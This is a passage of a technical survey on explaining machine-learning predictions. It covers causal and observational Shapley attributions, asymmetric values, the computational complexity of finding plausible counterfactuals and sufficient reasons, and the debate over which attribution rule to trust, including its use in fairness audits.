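The causal and interventional attributions are equal when no feature causes another, because intervening on some features then leaves the others unchanged. The features may still be statistically dependent through a hidden common cause. For example, if a model's features are fever and cough, and the data don't record the flu that causes both, the causal attributions equal the interventional ones, but the observational ones may differ.

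### Recovering the effects from data

The causal rule needs a causal graph in addition to the model and the data distribution, which are enough for the other two rules. The rain data would look the same if wet roads caused rain, but setting the rain would then have no effect on the road, and the causal attributions for the app's warning would change from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0 and 0.5. The direction of the arrow therefore has to come from outside knowledge or further assumptions.

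Even a correct graph may not be enough to determine the effect of an intervention if some causes are hidden. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden variable U and a noise term E, which are independent and average zero. X₁ equals U in two possible worlds, but X₂ = X₁ − U + E in world A and X₂ = E in world B. Without an intervention, X₁ − U is zero, so the two worlds produce identical data. Setting X₁ to 1 raises the average of X₂ to 1 in world A but leaves it at 0 in world B.

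If a model returns x₂ and we explain the input (1,1), the causal attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 in world A, and 0 and 1 in world B. No amount of data can show which pair is correct. A causal effect is called identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it, so the effect of X₁ is not identifiable here.

Standard algorithms can test whether the effect of setting one coalition is identifiable, but n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. Jung and colleagues give a condition that covers all of them at once. Two variables are linked if they share a hidden cause, and the attributions are identifiable if no chain of these links connects a variable to one of its direct effects. Checking this takes time proportional to n³, or about 216,000 steps for 60 features. The condition fails in the example because U influences both X₁ and X₂.

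The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Witter and colleagues prove that the attributions are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable. With 60 features, this takes 60 tests instead of 2⁶⁰.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the features. When the model is known, some attributions may be identifiable even if a test fails. If the model in the example returned x₂ + x₃ instead, and X₃ were unrelated to the other features, the attribution of x₃ would be x₃ − E[X₃] in both worlds.

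### Computing the values once the graph is known

Identifiability only guarantees that each v(S) has a definite value. The Shapley formula still adds up exponentially many of these values, and the polynomial-time result of Jung and colleagues does not cover this sum, which they estimate by sampling random feature orders.

In simulations with three features and three different graphs, the rank correlation between feature importance under the best estimates and under the true causal values was between 0.8 and 1. For observational attributions it was −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. These correlations show how much the two definitions can differ, but they can't show which one explains better because the causal values were taken as the truth.

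For some distributions, exact causal attribution is much easier than observational attribution. One example is naive Bayes data in which the class causes the other features, as flu causes fever and cough, with a model that returns the class. Computing the observational attributions is NP-hard (with the caveat about the length of the probabilities). But intervening on the other features doesn't change the class, just as giving someone a cough doesn't give them flu, so the causal attributions are x₀ − E[X₀] for the class and 0 for every other feature.

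This advantage extends to other models. For a coalition that lacks the class, the causal v(S) averages over the classes, weighted by their overall probabilities. The features are independent within each class and the weights are the same for every coalition, so we can use the method for independent features in each class and combine the results. Causal attribution for these data therefore takes polynomial time for decision trees, linear regressions and every other kind of model that is tractable with independent features.

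In a Bayesian network of arbitrary shape, exact causal attribution is #P-hard even for a model that returns a single feature, because that feature's average can be computed from the attributions and is itself #P-hard to compute. Causal attributions are easier to estimate. If the network has no hidden common causes, we can draw inputs in causal order, so sampling works as well as it does for the interventional rule. Observational attributions, however, can be NP-hard to estimate even roughly.

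With thousands of features, a single random order takes thousands of runs of the model. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, consider sampling too computationally demanding for such data, which include measurements of gene activity. They instead move the input gradually from a reference to x along a path that follows the causal graph, and add up the model's gradients along the way. The results are not Shapley values, but on a synthetic benchmark the method matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values and reduced the running time from hours to minutes.

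### Coalitions with the same effect

Many coalitions can have the same causal value. Suppose clouds cause rain, rain causes wet roads, and the model reads only the wet road. Once someone has set the rain, also setting the clouds makes no difference, because clouds affect the road only through rain. The eight coalitions form four classes:

| Coalitions | What determines the output |
|---|---|
| none | nothing set |
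| {clouds} | clouds |
| {rain}, {clouds, rain} | rain |
| all four that contain the wet road | wet road |

The smallest coalition in each class is called an irreducible set. An earlier paper by Parafita and colleagues, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), used irreducible sets to avoid evaluating the same effect twice. Witter and colleagues use them to compute the attributions exactly. They add up the Shapley weights within each class, so that each class needs only one evaluation. For the wet road, this gives

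φ = v(wet road) − 1/2 × v(rain) − 1/6 × v(clouds) − 1/3 × v(∅).

If it rains with probability 0.9 on cloudy days and 0.1 on clear days, and half of all days are cloudy, the four values are 1, 0.9, 0.82 and 0.5. The attributions are then about 0.247 for the wet road, 0.147 for rain and 0.107 for clouds.

The algorithm finds the classes without listing every coalition by working only with the largest coalition in each class. It starts from the set of all features. It finds the members whose effect can reach the output without passing through another member, and removes each in turn. Each removal gives the largest coalition of another class. In the example, it removes the wet road, then rain, then clouds. The total time is proportional to the number of classes times the sum of the graph's size and the time for one evaluation.

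A chain of 60 features has 61 classes, counting the empty coalition, if the model reads only the last feature. But if a model reads a feature directly, no other feature can block its effect. A model that reads k features therefore has at least 2ᵏ classes, and one that reads all n features has 2ⁿ, so the method saves no computation. The method is more useful for explaining a real-world outcome with few direct causes.

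Witter and colleagues tested this use on 156 datasets, with graphs learned from the data. The number of classes was often far below 2ⁿ. They also offer an estimator for limited budgets that never evaluates the same class twice. Its error fell to rounding error once the budget reached the number of classes, while Leverage SHAP still had errors with twice that budget. The tests treated the learned graphs as correct, so they measure the accuracy of the computation, not of the causal claims.

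### Orders that follow the arrows

Asymmetric Shapley values apply the observational rule only to orders in which causes come before their effects. In the rain example, the only such order is rain and then the wet road. For the app's warning, rain therefore gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the wet road gets 0.1.

In a permitted order, the features before any given one include all of their own causes. If there are no hidden common causes, these coalitions have equal observational and causal values, so the causal rule would give the same asymmetric values.

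Companeetz and colleagues prove that these values are tractable for models such as decision trees when the data are naive Bayes. They also give an exact algorithm for graphs that are rooted trees, in which one feature is the root and every other feature has exactly one direct cause. The algorithm groups the permitted orders by which features come before feature i, since these determine the change in expected output when i is added. A tree with l leaves and depth h has at most hˡ + 1 groups, and finding and counting them takes time polynomial in their number. The groups depend only on the graph, so an analyst can reuse them for every model and input.

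The number of groups depends more on the number of leaves than on the depth of the tree, although Companeetz and colleagues expect few groups when the tree is shallow. Suppose one feature starts three separate chains of 20 features each. There are about 6 × 10²⁶ permitted orders, but a feature in one of the chains has only 21 × 21 = 441 groups, because each of the other two chains can have between 0 and 20 features before it. A naive Bayes graph with 59 children is as shallow as possible, yet each child has 2⁵⁸ groups. The polynomial-time theorem for naive Bayes data uses independence instead of these groups.

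If the number of leaves stays fixed as n grows, the number of groups is polynomial in n. Expected outputs of decision trees are also quick to compute for these graphs, so exact asymmetric attribution of decision trees takes polynomial time. In a test, the standard Child network, simplified by removing some arrows, had 7.41 × 10¹¹ permitted orders but only about 2,003 groups per feature on average. The program found all the groups in less than a second.

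For other graphs, we can sample permitted orders. Counting them exactly is intractable in general, but random-walk algorithms draw them almost uniformly in polynomial time. Companeetz and colleagues also require a way to draw the missing features given the known ones. If the Bayesian network is also the causal graph, this is always easy, because the known features include all their causes and we can draw the rest in causal order. On Child, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average relative error of about 8 percent, with the largest errors for very small attributions.

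Restricting the orders also changes how features share credit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that a cause never gets credit for what it adds once its effect is known. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when it rains and the road is wet. Each is true about half the time, and rain barely affects the road, so the two are almost independent. When both are true, ordinary Shapley values give each feature about 0.375. The asymmetric values are about 0.25 for rain and 0.5 for the wet road, because the wet road always comes second and gets all the credit for the combination.

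Sun and colleagues also criticise the causal rule for forcing the effect to its observed value without the cause that helped produce it. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the graph, rather than the features, as the players. They estimate its values by sampling permitted orders of the arrows.

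## The nearest counterfactual that is also plausible

An applicant who was refused a loan may care less about how much each feature contributed than about what would change the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. The resulting input may be impossible, so many methods also require it to be plausible. This requirement can make an easy problem hard, much as the observational rule does for attribution.

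In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) state the basic task as a yes/no problem. Given a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, an input x with n binary features, and a budget k, can we change the output by changing at most k features?

If k is small, we can try every possible change, whatever the model is. With 60 features, there are only 36,050 ways to change one, two or three of them, but more than 75 billion ways to change ten, so we need a better method when k is larger.

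### Sorting the weights

Suppose a bank uses a linear classifier that approves applicants who score at least 5 points:

| Feature | Points | Applicant | Gain from changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 3 | yes | −3 |
| Owns a home | 1 | no | +1 |
| Has a mortgage | 4 | no | +4 |
| Missed a payment | −2 | yes | +2 |
| Has savings | 1 | no | +1 |

The applicant has 3 − 2 = 1 point and needs 4 more. With a budget of k changes, we sort the gains and make the k changes with the largest positive gains. If these don't reach the threshold, no other k changes will, because each feature's gain is the same whatever else we change. Here one change, getting a mortgage, is enough.

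Counterfactuals are much easier to compute here than Shapley values. Finding a counterfactual requires sorting 60 numbers, which takes a few hundred steps, while computing Shapley values for the same classifier's decision is #P-hard, even with independent features.

For a decision tree, we look at each leaf with the opposite decision, count the features that x would have to change to reach it, and take the smallest count. Barceló and colleagues extend this to free binary decision diagrams, which can merge branches but never test a feature twice on the same path. For ReLU networks, they prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and its yes-answers are quick to check.

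The proof for networks needs only a few layers, so it doesn't show whether depth makes the problem harder. Barceló and colleagues find some evidence that it does by treating k as a separate parameter. If the weights have few digits and an unproven assumption about circuits holds, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

### Adding a plausibility check

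The advice to get a mortgage is useless to someone who doesn't own a home. We can rule it out with a plausibility check, a second classifier π that accepts an input if it could belong to the data. The nearest plausible counterfactual is the smallest change that flips the decision and gives an input π accepts. If π rejects inputs with a mortgage but no home, the applicant needs both a home and a mortgage, which bring the score to 6.

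A few simple rules add little work. We can try every setting of the features in the rules and, for each setting that breaks no rule, sort the gains of the other features as before. If the rules involve ten features, this takes at most 1,024 sorts.

*PACE* (2026) tests a method that uses such rules. Its counterfactuals had an average distance of 0.354 to their five nearest training rows, compared with 0.944 for a search without the rules. This suggests that simple rules can keep counterfactuals close to real data, but the test used one dataset and handwritten rules.

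Rules may not be enough for more complicated data. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies small images as "0" or "1". The check has to recognise every image of either digit and reject everything else, which may require a neural network even though the classifier is a small tree.

When a ReLU network checks plausibility, the problem is NP-complete even for a linear classifier that copies one feature. The proof starts with a list of clauses over n true/false variables, as in the 3-SAT reduction for voting forests. We use one feature for each variable and an extra feature x₀. The classifier outputs x₀, and the input to explain is all zeros. The check accepts an input if x₀ = 0 or if the other features satisfy every clause. A ReLU network can compute this check because it can simulate any Boolean circuit without being much larger than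 the circuit.

To change the decision, we must set x₀ to 1. The new input is then plausible only if the other features satisfy all the clauses. If we allow n + 1 changes, a plausible counterfactual exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. So it is hard to find any plausible counterfactual, let alone the nearest one.

### The check as a model to explain

Amir and colleagues prove more generally that finding the nearest plausible counterfactual is at least as hard as treating the plausibility check as the model and finding its nearest counterfactual, with no plausibility requirement.

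To prove this, suppose we want the counterfactual nearest to x for a classifier h from the class of plausibility checks. We build a classifier f that accepts only x, and a check π that accepts an input if h classifies it differently from x. Any change to x changes the output of f, so the plausible counterfactuals for f are exactly the inputs that π accepts. The nearest of these is the nearest ordinary counterfactual for h.

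This argument needs very little from the model being explained, which only has to be able to accept a single input. A linear classifier can do this. For x = (1,1,0,1,0), we can use weights of 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 2.5. The input x scores 3, and every other input scores 2 or less. The class of checks has to include the opposite of each of its members, which for a network only means changing signs in the last layer. (The theorem as printed swaps these two requirements, but the proof uses them as described here.)

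Finding the nearest plausible counterfactual for a model is at least as hard as finding the nearest counterfactual of any kind, because the plausibility check might accept every input. Amir and colleagues show that if either the model or the check is a ReLU network, the problem is exactly as hard as explaining a ReLU network, so in that sense the more complicated of the two determines the difficulty.

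### Sufficient reasons

The same theorem covers sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the decision. In the loan example, having no mortgage isn't a sufficient reason for the refusal, because someone with a permanent job, a home, savings and no missed payments would score 5 without a mortgage. Having no mortgage and no savings is sufficient, because the highest possible score is then 4.

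With a plausibility check, the decision only has to stay the same for plausible inputs. Owning no home then becomes a sufficient reason on its own, because it rules out a mortgage and the best possible score is again 4. The check leaves fewer inputs for which a sufficient reason must hold and fewer from which to choose a counterfactual, so it never makes the smallest sufficient reason larger or the nearest counterfactual closer.

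Sufficient reasons can be harder to find than counterfactuals. One run of the model shows whether a change alters the decision, but a sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every way of filling in the other features. For ReLU networks, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose yes-answers could be checked quickly with a fast solver for NP problems. Most theorists think Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP.

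For a linear classifier without a check, we can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting, as with counterfactuals. Adding a ReLU network as the check makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Building the check into the model

If the model f and the plausibility check π are of the same kind, we may be able to combine them into a single model of that kind and find its nearest counterfactual without a separate check. If the original decision is 0, the combined model is "f AND π", which outputs 1 only when f outputs 1 and the input passes the check. If the original decision is 1, the combined model is "f OR NOT π".

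This works for ReLU networks, because we can place two of them side by side and join their outputs in an extra layer. It also works for decision trees, where we build "f AND π" by replacing each accepting leaf of f with a copy of π's tree and removing any test of a feature that the path has already tested. The number of leaves in the combined tree is at most the product of the two leaf counts (10,000 if f has 50 leaves and π has 200), so finding the nearest plausible counterfactual takes polynomial time.

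Amir and colleagues claim the same for free binary decision diagrams, but this can't be right unless P = NP. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, list joining two such diagrams with AND as impossible in polynomial time under that condition's negation, P ≠ NP. The published construction removes repeated tests separately on each path. A tree has only one path to each node, but a diagram can have exponentially many, and different paths may need different tests removed.

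A short reduction shows that the problem itself is hard for these diagrams. The reduction starts with a list of clauses and gives every appearance of a variable its own feature. One small diagram can check that all the clauses hold, because it reads each feature once. Another can check that all the copies of each variable agree. If the first diagram is the model and the second is the plausibility check, any plausible input that the model accepts gives an assignment that satisfies every clause. Finding the nearest counterfactual is therefore hard for the pair, even though it is easy for either diagram alone.

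Linear classifiers can't absorb linear checks either, unless P = NP. Amir and colleagues prove this with the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose a funding agency approves a list of projects if they cost at most 13 million. The plausibility check accepts only lists that cost at least 13 million, because no past applicant asked for less. An applicant proposes projects costing 3, 5, 8 and 9 million, and the agency rejects the list. A plausible counterfactual must cost exactly 13 million, so the applicant has to drop the projects costing 3 and 9 million. If both limits were 15 million, no plausible counterfactual would exist.

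So the combined problem is at least as hard as the model or the check alone, and it can be harder than both. As with other linear classifiers in earlier sections, a table of running totals solves the problem quickly if the weights are small whole numbers.

### Searching and averaging

Ordinary counterfactuals and interventional attribution both use inputs that may never occur. Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible, like switching to observational attribution, means taking account of which feature values occur together. Either change can make a model that copies one feature go from trivial to hard to explain.

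Finding a plausible counterfactual and computing an observational attribution are hard for different reasons. The first requires searching for one input that meets several conditions, while the second requires averaging over many inputs and dividing by a number that changes with each coalition.

Suppose an input counts as plausible only if it appears in a given dataset. To find the nearest plausible counterfactual, we scan the rows, keep those with the opposite decision, and choose the one that differs from x in the fewest features. This takes one pass through the data, so it is fast for any model that is quick to run. By contrast, exact observational attribution with the same dataset is #P-hard, even for a decision tree with one test.

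Sampling also helps less with searching, because a random sample will probably miss a single acceptable input among 2⁶⁰.

### Results by model

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey the known results. They treat sufficient reasons as one kind of semifactual, an explanation of what could change without affecting the decision. The table gives the main results for the smallest explanations of each kind:

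| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree or free decision diagram | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, yes/no features | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Additive tree ensemble | NP-hard | Not listed |
| Vote of linear classifiers or of decision diagrams | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
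| Linear classifier, diagram or ReLU network, with a ReLU network as the check | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Additive tree ensembles are easy to explain under the interventional rule, but their nearest counterfactuals are hard to find because the decision depends on whether the sum of all the trees' outputs passes a threshold.

Some entries in the survey are polynomial only in a weaker sense. The survey lists sufficient reasons for decision trees as polynomial, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest one is NP-complete. We can start with all the features and remove unnecessary ones one at a time, which quickly gives a sufficient reason from which no more features can be dropped.

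The same applies to monotonic classifiers, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an acceptance into a refusal. The charity shop's rule, which accepts any set of volunteers that covers every shift, is monotonic. The nearest counterfactual to an empty rota is the smallest such set, which is NP-hard to find, although the survey lists finding counterfactuals for monotonic classifiers as polynomial. It is easy to call in everyone and then send people home until nobody else can be spared, but the remaining set may not be the smallest.

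How hard it is to check an explanation also depends on how counterfactuals are defined. For classifiers written as Boolean formulas, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that checking a proposed explanation takes linear time for some kinds of counterfactual and is coNP-complete for others.

### Why approximation is hard too

A counterfactual that changes a few more features than necessary might still be useful. But Weng and colleagues (2018) showed that for ReLU networks with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, unless P = NP. For 1,000 neurons, this factor is about 7.

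Artelt and colleagues prove a much stronger result for a different objective, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The model f now outputs a number, and we want an input x′ whose output is close to a target t. We minimise

(f(x′) − t)² + λ × (cost of the change),

where the cost could be the number of changed features and λ sets how much it matters. For any polynomial p(n), where n is the size of the model, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor 2^p(n) of the minimum, unless P = NP. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with discrete inputs.

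The proof for trees turns each clause of a 3-SAT problem into a small tree. The tree outputs 0 if the input satisfies the clause and a large number otherwise, chosen so that the average over all the trees is at least M if any clause is unsatisfied. The target is 0 and λ is 1. The objective value is therefore at most the number of features for an input that satisfies every clause, and at least M² for any other input.

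Suppose there are 60 variables and an algorithm guarantees a result within a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ of the minimum objective value. We choose M so that M² is greater than 60 × 2¹⁰⁰. If a solution exists, the minimum is at most 60, so the algorithm must return an input whose objective value is less than M², which has to be a solution. M is about 8.7 × 10¹⁵, which has only 16 digits. In general, the number of digits grows only polynomially, so the reduction is fast.

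We can also divide the model's outputs by M and set λ to 1/M², which divides the objective by M². If a solution exists, the minimum is now less than 10⁻³⁰, and any input that breaks a clause gives an objective of at least 1. The factor can be enormous because the minimum is so close to zero.

Any input that satisfies the clauses changes at most 60 features, so it can't be far from the best. The hard part is again finding any such input. The result therefore doesn't mean that fast methods find inputs 2¹⁰⁰ times too far away. Unlike in many of the attribution proofs, allowing a small additive error doesn't make the problem easier, because even estimating the minimum to within 0.4 would reveal whether a solution exists.

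### What users can still get

Artelt and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations may still be useful for complicated models despite these results, because users may not need the best one. Popular search methods often stop at a change that is better than similar changes but not necessarily the best overall, and people still find the results useful. Artelt and colleagues recommend studying how these methods perform on average rather than in the worst case. They accept that some models may be unsuitable for applications that require the exact optimum.

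Their own theorem shows that no fast method can always find even a poor approximation, so this reply depends on real models being easier than the ones in the proofs. They usually are easier in one respect, because data such as a bank's records contain many approved applicants, each a plausible counterfactual for someone the bank refused. We can start from the closest one and undo its differences from the refused applicant one at a time, as long as the result is still approved and still passes the plausibility check. This always produces a valid counterfactual, though it may not be the nearest.

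Exact methods can also work on hard problems of moderate size. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) prove hardness results but still compute explanations in practice, using integer quadratic programming and solvers for logic problems.

Most of the proofs assume yes/no or other discrete features, and continuous features can change how hard the problem is. For nearest-neighbour models with continuous features, finding the nearest counterfactual takes polynomial time if we measure straight-line distance, but it is NP-complete if we add up the sizes of the changes in each feature. For continuous features in general, Artelt and colleagues note that little is known about how close popular gradient-based methods come to the best counterfactual.

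They also found no complexity results for causal counterfactuals, which account for how changing one feature changes others. If a permanent job leads the applicant to build up savings, one action changes two features, so the plan with the fewest actions may not change the fewest features. Artelt and colleagues call the lack of complexity results alarming because people use counterfactuals to decide what to do.

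## Choosing between the two, and how far either can be trusted

Interventional attributions are usually easier to compute than observational ones, but Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between them depends on the application. Interventional attributions are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular program behaves, while observational attributions are "true to the data" and suit someone who uses a model to learn about the world. They test this with linear models on loan data and gene data.

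### Linear models with correlated features

For a linear model, the interventional attribution of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), whatever the correlations. For the observational rule, Chen and colleagues assume normally distributed features and derive

φ = βT₁μ + βT₂x,

where the matrices T₁ and T₂ depend only on the correlations and spreads of the features. Building these matrices exactly takes their algorithm exponential time, which, as noted earlier, doesn't prove that the problem itself is hard. But the algorithm only has to build them once, and each further input then takes a few matrix multiplications. An analyst can also estimate the matrices from random feature orders and reuse them for every input.

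One of the paper's test models is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. For the input (1,1,1), the interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the observational attributions are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. With ρ = 0.8, x₂ gets 2.4 and x₃ gets 2.6. This correlation moves the attributions of x₂ and x₃ closer together, even though the model gives the two features different weights.

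### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. Replacing features in the interventional order reduced the log-odds far more than using the observational order, which gives credit to correlated features that barely affect the output. They therefore prefer interventional values for applicants who want to know why the model refused them.

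This result follows from the design of the test. Setting feature i to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's interventional attribution, so no other ranking could do better. The test also changes one feature at a time and holds the others fixed. If a higher income would also reduce an applicant's debts, causal attribution is closer to what the applicant needs.

The gene data combine real measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia with a simulated drug response. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of their activities plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. Up to each position, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

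The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Suppose gene A affects the response, but the model keeps gene B, which has a correlation of 0.9 with A. If B has weight 1 and both genes are one standard deviation above average, the interventional attributions are 0 for A and 1 for B, and the observational ones are 0.45 and 0.55. A researcher using the observational attributions to choose genes for laboratory tests would consider A, although B still ranks higher. The researcher couldn't tell from the attributions which gene is the cause.

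An elastic net, a regression that spreads weight among correlated features, found these genes about as well with interventional values as observational attribution did. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the observational matrices took six hours.

### What each side objects to

Janzing and colleagues object that the observational rule gives credit to features the program never reads. They tested both rules on linear models trained on smartphone movement data and found that the observational rule had larger errors. But they measured error as the distance from βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional formula, so the interventional values could be wrong only because of estimation error.

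Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, reach the opposite conclusion. They take the observational Shapley values as the true ones and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. The two groups disagree even about linear models because each takes its own definition as the truth, so no experiment of this kind can settle the dispute.

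The objection to the interventional rule is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". Nothing in training ensures that the model's output for such a record is sensible.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tests this objection with artificial data. Each normal row has 20 noisy readings of the same hidden bit, and in each outlier the first five readings point to the opposite bit. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every row correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five readings. Interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. Observational explanations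 failed far less often.

The interventional rule fails here because it mixes readings of 0 from one row with readings of 1 from another, which creates new outliers. Its attributions still describe how the forest responds to mixed readings, but they don't explain well why this row is unusual.

Frye and colleagues also point out that any two models that agree on the data have the same observational attributions. In the copied-feature example from the first section, a model that returns x₂ instead of x₁ has the same observational attributions, but its interventional ones change from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5. Whether the two models should get the same explanation depends on whether the user cares how they behave on (0,1) and (1,0).

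*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) holds, as Chen and colleagues do, that no choice of distribution is right in general. It recommends the observational rule when impossible combinations of feature values could cause problems and the analyst can estimate the joint distribution reasonably well.

### Attempts at a middle way

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, start from the baseline rule and multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the input:

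v(S) = f(x_S; r_rest) × p(x_S; r_rest).

If the model's output f is multiplied by the input density p, unlikely inputs have little effect on the attributions, and evaluating a coalition takes one run of the model. But the attributions then explain f × p instead of f. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give an example with two independent standard normal features and f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f, so the product depends only on x₂. The feature x₁ therefore gets an attribution of 0, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

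Blöbaum and Minorics also co-wrote the paper by Janzing and colleagues. Their later proposal, ManifoldShap, fills in missing features by intervention but keeps only the results that fall in a region Z of plausible inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

In practice, a trained classifier determines which inputs belong to Z, and the attributions can depend heavily on which ones it includes. In the rain example from the section on causal graphs, the model outputs 1 when it rains, and the interventional attributions were 0.5 for rain and 0 for the wet road. If Z includes all four combinations of rain and road, ManifoldShap gives the same values when the intervention acts only on the program's inputs. If Z excludes the two rarer combinations (rain with a dry road, and a wet road without rain), each feature gets 0.25.

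Restricting the inputs can also make attribution hard again. Suppose the features are independent fair bits, the model returns x₀, and we explain the input of all zeros. Let Z consist of this input and every input with x₀ = 1 whose other features satisfy a given set of 3-SAT clauses. If N assignments satisfy the clauses, the average output within Z is N/(N + 1), so the attributions add up to −N/(N + 1). Their sum is 0 if the clauses have no solution and at most −1/2 otherwise, so even a rough estimate of it is NP-hard to compute.

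### Can exact values mislead?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They use independent yes/no features with all inputs equally likely, so their criticism applies to both rules. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, and they would expect a feature to have a non-zero attribution exactly when it is relevant.

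A small example shows how this can fail. A shop charges members 1 euro for delivery. Non-members pay 4 euros for a small order and nothing for a large one. The four combinations of membership and order size are equally common. We want to explain the fee for a member with a large order.

| Known features | Expected fee |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| membership | 1 |
| large order | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

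Membership alone guarantees the fee of 1 euro, so the order size is irrelevant. But membership gets an attribution of 0, because it lowers the expected fee by 0.5 if it is added first and raises it by 0.5 if it is added second. The large order gets an attribution of −0.5.

Huang and Marques-Silva's smallest example is milder. The model returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ otherwise, and the input is (1,0,1). The irrelevant feature x₃ gets 1/8, but the other two get values larger in magnitude, −1/4 and −3/8. They found actual reversals by searching through functions of four features, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that reversals exist for any number of features.

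A defender of Shapley values can reply that they answer a different question. They divide the difference between this fee and the average fee among the features, and learning that an order is large does lower the expected fee. Someone who wants to know what guaranteed the fee needs a sufficient reason instead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* warns that people will read the attributions as relevance anyway and look in the wrong place for the causes of a prediction. This is a good reason not to use attributions to decide which features can be ignored.

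The critics have also changed their view of what is wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the whole concept fundamentally flawed and suggests that some coalitions shouldn't count. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by saying that the many counterexamples to the standard one are evidence enough. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the usual value function and proposes a replacement.

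One value function that respects relevance gives 1 to coalitions that guarantee the prediction and 0 to all others. In the shop example, membership then gets an attribution of 1 and order size gets 0. But Huang and Marques-Silva point out that such a repair makes attributions harder to compute. For deterministic, decomposable circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent, while deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing attributions that are zero exactly for the irrelevant features would also settle which features are relevant, so no polynomial-time method can do it for these circuits unless P = NP.

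### Auditing for a protected attribute

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model discriminates by sex. Let x₁ be the applicant's sex and x₂ another column that always matches it in the data, with each value occurring half the time. For the input (1,1), three possible models give these attributions for sex:

| Model output | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
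| x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | 0 |

An exact, non-zero interventional value for sex proves that the model uses sex, because changing sex alone must change the output for some input. That input may not resemble any real applicant. For example, the model x₁ − x₂ uses sex but returns 0 for everyone in the data, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal there.

An interventional value of zero doesn't prove that the model treats men and women alike, because the model may use a substitute such as x₂. Nor does it prove that the model ignores the column. In the delivery example, the fee depends on membership, yet membership's value is zero because its effects cancel.

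A non-zero observational value for sex proves that sex carries information about the output, at least when certain other features are known, but not that the model uses sex as an input. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value wasn't. They suggest using observational values to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for it.

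An observational value of zero is weak evidence too, because positive and negative changes can cancel here as well.

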